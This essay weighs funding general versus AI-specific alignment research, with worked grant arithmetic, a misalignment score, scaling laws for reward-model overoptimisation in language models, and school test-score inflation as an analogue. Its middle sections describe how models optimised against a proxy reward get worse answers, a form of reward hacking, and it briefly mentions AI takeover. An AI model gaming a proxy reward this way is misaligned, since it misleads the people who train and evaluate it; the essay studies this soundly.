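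The other half of the plan is to automate research, with AI systems writing proofs and running experiments while people choose directions. The founders argue that theory makes automation safer because a false idea would have to survive both a proof and an experiment. Even so, they are "not confident that automation will work in time". Some mistakes will be hard to catch because doing so takes research judgement, and a proof about a simplified model can't show that the real system resembles it.

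Resolution weakens the argument that only a general programme will produce deep theory. Its founders, whose approach resembles Shannon's more than Wiener's, expect to draw on game theory, complexity theory and learning theory without studying firms or courts.

But Resolution also makes the next AI-specific grant less valuable, at least in alignment theory. The founders say a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how funders can spend their money, and Resolution may worsen it by recruiting the same people. They also think much more philanthropic money may arrive through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public. If people are scarcer than money, another million dollars may mostly raise salaries. Institutional economists and sociologists come from a different pool, so funding them takes nobody away from Resolution. The general science of alignment has perhaps a few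 dozen people at most, and far fewer funders than AI-specific research who would step in if one withdrew.

### A worked comparison

Tractability and urgency pull against the size of the prize, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose two grants cost the same:

- A general grant has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 100 units, and the result takes ten years.
- A specific grant has a 40% chance of producing a result worth 10 units, and the result takes two years.

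With no deadline, the general grant is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average, and the specific grant is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. The general grant is better, although it fails 19 times in 20.

Now suppose a decisive period has a 15% chance of beginning each year, and once it begins, new research can no longer influence how AI turns out. The chance that it hasn't begun is 0.85², or 72%, after two years and 0.85¹⁰, or just under 20%, after ten. If a result counts only when it arrives before the decisive period, the specific grant is worth 4 × 0.7225 = 2.89 and the general grant 5 × 0.197 = 0.98.

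The two grants have equal value when the yearly chance of the decisive period arriving is about 2.8%. Let q be the chance of getting through a year without it. The specific grant is worth 4q² and the other is worth 5q¹⁰, which are equal when q⁸ = 0.8, so q is about 0.972. On these numbers, anyone who thinks the yearly chance is clearly higher than 2.8% should prefer the specific grant.

A general result may keep some of its value after the deadline, though, because a better understanding of why school tests or company targets go wrong might help schools and companies whatever happens with AI. Suppose half the value comes from institutions and survives the deadline. At a yearly chance of 15%, the general grant is then worth 2.5 + 2.5 × 0.197 = 2.99, slightly more than the specific grant.

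| Yearly chance of the decisive period | Specific grant | General grant, all value lost at the deadline | General grant, half the value survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| about 2.8% | 3.78 | 3.78 | 4.39 |
| 15% | 2.89 | 0.98 | 2.99 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

The last row is roughly what Legg's forecast would imply if minimal AGI were decisive, which it may well not be. At that rate, most specific results would come too late even if they took only two years, so the surviving half of the general grant outweighs them. Great urgency favours work that finishes in weeks or whose value doesn't depend on the deadline.

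The general grant's lead at 15% is far too small to rely on. It disappears if the chance of success is 4.8% instead of 5%, or if the share of the value that survives is 47% instead of half, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely. Three earlier cross-domain programmes failed to find the general theory they wanted, but three failures are too few to distinguish a 5% chance of success from a 20% one. All three would fail 86% of the time if each had a 5% chance, and about half the time if each had a 20% chance.

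The values of 100 and 10 are even harder to defend, because nobody has a unit for comparing a law about proxies with a better way to train a model. The share that survives is also doubtful. If an AI takeover makes the period decisive, there may be no schools left to benefit. If AI changes little about schools, economists and education researchers might have found the same result without the grant, in which case a funder shouldn't credit the grant with it.

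The example also assumes that each grant succeeds or fails once, on a fixed date. A specific grant that succeeds in two years can lead to another, and a general programme can produce something useful in its third year and nothing afterwards. Splitting the ten-year grant into two-year stages would help the funder most, because the funder could stop after the first stage if no testable prediction had appeared. Only a fifth of the money would have been spent by then, so the general programme would need a much smaller chance of success to be worth starting.

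## Results that would show a general science is paying off

A funder who pays for a general programme in stages has to decide beforehand what results would justify the next payment. The table ranks five possible results from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Each can look like progress even when nothing has carried over between institutions and AI.

| Result | How it can mislead | What would rule that out |
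|---|---|---|
| Papers and meetings | The group renames something specialists already knew | Specialists in both fields can say what is new |
| Recruits who stay | They would have come anyway | A comparison with people who narrowly missed a place |
| One measure that works in two domains | The formula accepts any inputs, and its inventors choose them | Other people supply the inputs, and the score predicts something |
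| A prediction from one domain that comes true in another | Specialists expected it already, or the group made twenty predictions and reported one | Publication in advance, next to the specialists' own forecast |
| A design change that outsiders adopt | They follow a fashion, or had their own reasons | A trial against the old design |

The easiest mistake is to count a new name for a known problem as a result. A group could describe teaching to the test as "over-optimisation of an educational proxy", hold a workshop on it and publish a paper without teaching head teachers or AI developers anything. Attracting recruits is slightly better evidence that a general science is paying off, but some of PIBBSS's best recruits ended up doing AI-specific work.

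Adoption ranks highest because outsiders risk their own money and reputation on the design. But a funder who wants evidence of shared laws, not just of a useful tool, should look for a successful prediction.

### A misalignment score for any group of agents

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a measure that could apply to people and AI systems alike. They adapted a 2017 model of public controversy, which measured how much of a population disagrees about a topic. Their score is the chance that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals, weighted by how much each agent cares:

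score = average over all pairs of c × √(w₁ × w₂)

Here c is the probability that the two goals conflict, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the agents give to their goals, from 0 to 1. In one example, a customer wants to avoid impulse buys (weight 0.6) and a shop's recommender system is set up to make the largest possible sale (weight 1). If the probability of conflict is 0.9, that pair scores 0.9 × √0.6, or 0.70. Averaging this score with those of the pairs that include the retailer gives 0.42 for household goods. The score for groceries is only 0.09, because the customer wants convenience and the system provides it.

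Kierans and colleagues say these results match their intuition, but they chose the weights and conflicts themselves. In a second example, about a self-driving car and a pedestrian, they took the car's weights from the penalties in a driving simulator and estimated the pedestrian's.

The score also doesn't measure whether an agent serves its principal. Suppose a teacher cares only about test scores, all 30 pupils want to learn, and the two goals conflict completely. The teacher conflicts with every pupil, but the pupils don't conflict with each other, so 30 of the 465 pairs conflict and the score is 0.06. With 10 pupils, 10 of the 55 pairs conflict and the score rises to 0.18, though the teacher serves the pupils just as badly. Comparing each pupil only with the teacher would fix this, and Kierans and colleagues discuss dropping the assumption that every agent is equally likely to be picked.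 But a cult whose members all share its goals would still get the best possible score, zero.

Kierans and colleagues leave companies and states to future work, so nobody has shown that their measure works in two domains. A fair trial would start by asking shoppers about their goals, without telling them what the answers are for. If the resulting score predicted which departments get the most returned goods, and a score built the same way predicted which schools get the most complaints, the measure would be useful in both domains.

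### How true reward rises and falls in language models

The best candidate for a transferable prediction comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how far a developer can optimise a model for high ratings before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They then trained smaller reward models on its scores and used those as proxies.

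One way to push is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward, measured as the gain over the starting model, follows

R = d(a − bd)

The distance d measures how far the chosen answers are from what the starting model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The constants a and b depend on the proxy.

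With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. These constants only illustrate the curve's shape, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 (d of about 3.2). They were therefore predicting results they had not yet seen, though within one domain. They wrote that confirming the results in other settings would be extremely valuable.

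They also found that noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a proxy is the true reward plus random error, and the reward and the error both follow bell curves, choosing answers that score higher on the proxy still improves the true reward, by a fixed share of the improvement in the proxy. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to fail in some other way, for instance on unusual answers. A reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which holds for ordinary answers but not for ten-page ones.

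For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula is instead R = d(a − b ln d). It also takes a much larger distance d than best-of-n to produce the same effect. So even on the same models, researchers can't use d to compare two methods of optimisation, and they should be cautious about applying it to schools.

Newer work adds the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers. They prove, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

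√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is d², the KL divergence the developer allows. Beyond a K of about log M, more optimisation can't help and may do harm. Data buy surprisingly little room. If the best gain were exactly proportional to √log M, then 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

In the experiments, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that case hardly distinguishes them. The predicted formula's advantage was clearer for larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also used a large model in place of human judges, and leave tests with human preferences to future work.

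### What school tests have shown

Education researchers detect overoptimisation in a similar way. They audit scores on a high-stakes test, whose results bring rewards or penalties, by comparing them with scores on a low-stakes test of the same subject that teachers have little reason to teach to.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced its test after 1986. Maths scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered by 1990. That year the researchers gave the old test to third-graders in 36 schools. After adjusting for changes in national norms, they found that the median school scored about six months of schooling lower on the old test than on the new one. Pupils did just as well on a parallel version of the new test, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain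 the gap. In reading, the median school had almost no gap.

The best-known case is the "Texas miracle" of the 1990s. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared scores on Texas's state test with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carries no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Texas did better in fourth-grade maths, where its NAEP gains were well above the national average.

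Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools who had just taken the state test. Schools with high averages on the state test scored barely higher than the rest on the other tests, even though results on those tests agreed closely with each other. The schools were not a representative sample, and one year of data isn't enough to trace a curve.

The Texas reading results also show why d must be measured separately. NAEP reading scores rose about as much in the rest of the country as in Texas, so the state's testing regime may have added nothing. On the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain is zero both at d = 0, where the test has changed nothing, and at d = 10, so a gain of zero doesn't show which value of d applies to a school.

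*Accountability, inequality, and achievement* (2016) comes closest to finding schools past the peak. In a large urban district, more pressure under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that penalised schools for low scores, was associated with higher state maths scores (the proxy) but lower audit scores (the measure of real performance) in both maths and reading. But this is an average effect of pressure, and it doesn't show that audit scores rose before they fell.

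The newest national evidence looks much milder. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state scores grew faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. The two trends still correlated at 0.74 to 0.83, so states with larger gains on their own tests usually had larger gains on NAEP too. This steady gap resembles the effect of noise in a proxy more than a rise and fall.

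Some gaps have nothing to do with teaching. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that Oklahoma's proficiency rate in fourth-grade reading jumped 24 points by 2024, after the state lowered the standard without announcing it. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps blames cheating and lax security for inflated scores in the 1980s and finds no evidence in the same data that high stakes caused the inflation.

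### A transfer test in full

To test the reward curve on schools, a group can use the audit score as the true reward and the state score as the proxy. For d, it can use the change in how teachers spend lesson time, which an observer can record without seeing any scores. The size of the penalty for low scores is a poor choice for d because it measures how much pressure the ministry applies, not how much schools change.

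Suppose a school raises test-style practice from 20% to 50% of its lessons. The KL divergence between the two timetables is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or 0.22, so d is 0.47. This scale differs from the one for language models, and a and b will differ too. But the best-of-n curve always peaks at a/2b and returns to zero at a/b, twice as far from the start. That ratio has no units, so the group can test it in schools. The table compares this prediction with those of the other two accounts.

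| Account | Where gains on the audit test vanish | Gain left at twice the peak distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n curve | 2 times the peak distance | None |
| Reinforcement-learning curve | 2.72 times the peak distance | 61% of the peak gain |
| Noise in the proxy only | Never | No peak, so gains keep growing |

If audit gains peaked in schools that spend half their lessons on practice, the best-of-n curve would predict that the gains disappear at d = 0.94, where practice takes up 82% of lessons. Perhaps few schools go that far. At 1.5 times the distance where gains peak, the best-of-n curve predicts 75% of the peak gain and the reinforcement-learning curve predicts 89%, a difference that only a large study could detect.

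The test would then have four steps:

1. Record lesson time and audit scores in a few hundred schools before the stakes change.
2. Raise the stakes by different amounts in randomly chosen schools and leave some alone, so that the group can subtract ordinary progress.
3. Fit the curve to schools that moved a short or medium distance, and publish a prediction for the others next to a forecast by education specialists.
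4. Only then look at the audit scores of the schools that moved furthest.

This follows Gao and colleagues, who fitted a formula at low n and tested it at high n. The third step matters because finding score inflation alone would show nothing new. Koretz and colleagues already expected to find it in 1991, based on earlier research on schools.

A cheaper version could use old data from Houston, where the same pupils have taken both a state test and a low-stakes test each spring since 1996. Corcoran, Jennings and Beveridge (2012) found in *Teacher effectiveness on high- and low-stakes tests* that about 60% of a teacher's effect on the low-stakes test lasted into the next year, against 40% on the state test. Differences in content, score ceilings and pupils' effort could explain part of any gap between such tests. Without records of lesson time, the group would have to replace d with the rise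 in state scores. This is a reasonable substitute, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike on that scale, but the ratio of 2 would no longer apply.

New studies might not need a second test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) describes trials that put unfamiliar audit questions inside the ordinary exam. Many of the questions worked as intended, but several null results suggest they are hard to design.

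The general claim would fail this test if audit scores kept rising as a fixed share of state scores at every level of pressure. It would also be doubtful if schools at the same d did well under one kind of pressure and badly under another. There is already some evidence of this. Deming's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that by the age of 25, low-scoring pupils whose Texas high schools were trying to avoid the lowest rating earned about $300 a year more than similar pupils whose schools were under less pressure. Those whose schools were trying to reach the second-highest rating earned about $748 less.

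Deming argues that schools took the easiest route. Large schools at risk of the lowest rating had to teach many pupils better, while smaller schools near a higher rating could reclassify a few weak pupils as needing special education, which removed their scores from the rating. Lesson time wouldn't capture this reclassification. A group could add it to its measure of d, but if the group adds a new term after every failure, it can fit the curve to any result.

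Two other results would count against the claim. If the fall in audit scores disappeared when outsiders ran the exams, Phelps's explanation would be the better one. If the specialists' forecast was as accurate as the curve, the work on language models would have added nothing. If no school moved far enough to reach a peak, the test would be inconclusive.

Even success would not show that schools and models share a mechanism, since unrelated things such as yeast growth and dishwasher sales can follow the same curve. An intervention would be stronger evidence of one. In language models, training the proxy on more comparisons lets the developer optimise against it further before true performance peaks. A ministry could widen the range of exam questions in some regions and check whether the peak there also moves outwards, and by as little as the work of Aouad and colleagues suggests.

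### How long to wait

Nature Asia reports that Lindell Bromham and colleagues examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council from 2010 to 2014 and found that those combining more distant fields were consistently less likely to win funding, whatever their main field. These proposals may have been weaker, but Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that reviewers from one discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project combines several. A panel for a general science should therefore include people who have done such work themselves, as well as a specialist from each field to spot results that the field already has under another name.

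Citations are a poor guide in the early years. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, physicists led by Vito Latora compared matched pairs of researchers in Britain. Those who crossed disciplines had less publication impact than specialists in the short run but eventually won more grants and more money. Winning more grants doesn't necessarily mean making more discoveries, and the result doesn't show how many years the disadvantage lasts. But it suggests that a funder who counted citations after two or three years would drop some groups too soon.

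The school calendar gives a firmer basis for time limits. A group that publishes a prediction in its first year can follow schools through the next school year and repeat the study once by the end of its third. A fair schedule might look like this:

| Check | What the group must have | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| One year | A published prediction, with numbers, for a domain it didn't use to form the theory, and access to the data | No possible result would count as failure, or specialists already predict the same |
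| Three years | The result of that test | The specialists' forecast was at least as good |
| Five years | A replication by an independent team, or a design change that outsiders adopted and that beat the old design in a trial | Only the group and its collaborators use the work |

### Do early targets kill basic research?

The obvious objection to a twelve-month check is that nobody can schedule a discovery. A theorist may need years to find the right definition, and a group facing the check will choose a safe prediction over an important one. The check would then become a proxy for progress, and the group would work to pass it.

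Requiring a specialist forecast only partly removes this serious risk. Specialists would usually make a safe prediction too, so it would fail the first check, but a trivial prediction that nobody had bothered to make could still pass. The funder could use the five-year replication as an audit by choosing the setting itself and not announcing it in advance.

The first check also doesn't require a finished theory. A group working on composite agents could instead promise that its definition will separate cults from happy families in a set of cases someone else wrote. If a theorist can't promise even that, a small personal fellowship suits the work better than a programme with staff and a budget for experiments.

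Checking programmes partway through may be worthwhile even if the checks stop some good ones. Suppose a full programme costs £5 million: £0.5 million in the first year, £2 million over the next two years and £2.5 million over the last two. If ten groups start, four pass the first check and one passes the second, the funder spends £15.5 million instead of £50 million. With £50 million, it could therefore start about 32 groups. Even if each check wrongly stopped a fifth of the good programmes, 64% of them would survive both, and the funder would end up with about twice as many good programmes as if it had paid for ten in full.

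That calculation assumes there are 32 groups worth starting, but the field probably has only a handful. With so few applicants, staged payments would mainly save money, and wrongly stopping a group would do more harm. So the funder should accept one failed prediction at the three-year check if the group can show which assumption was wrong and has published a new prediction that depends on correcting it. The funder should also promise a year's pay to any group it stops, or few people with secure jobs will join.
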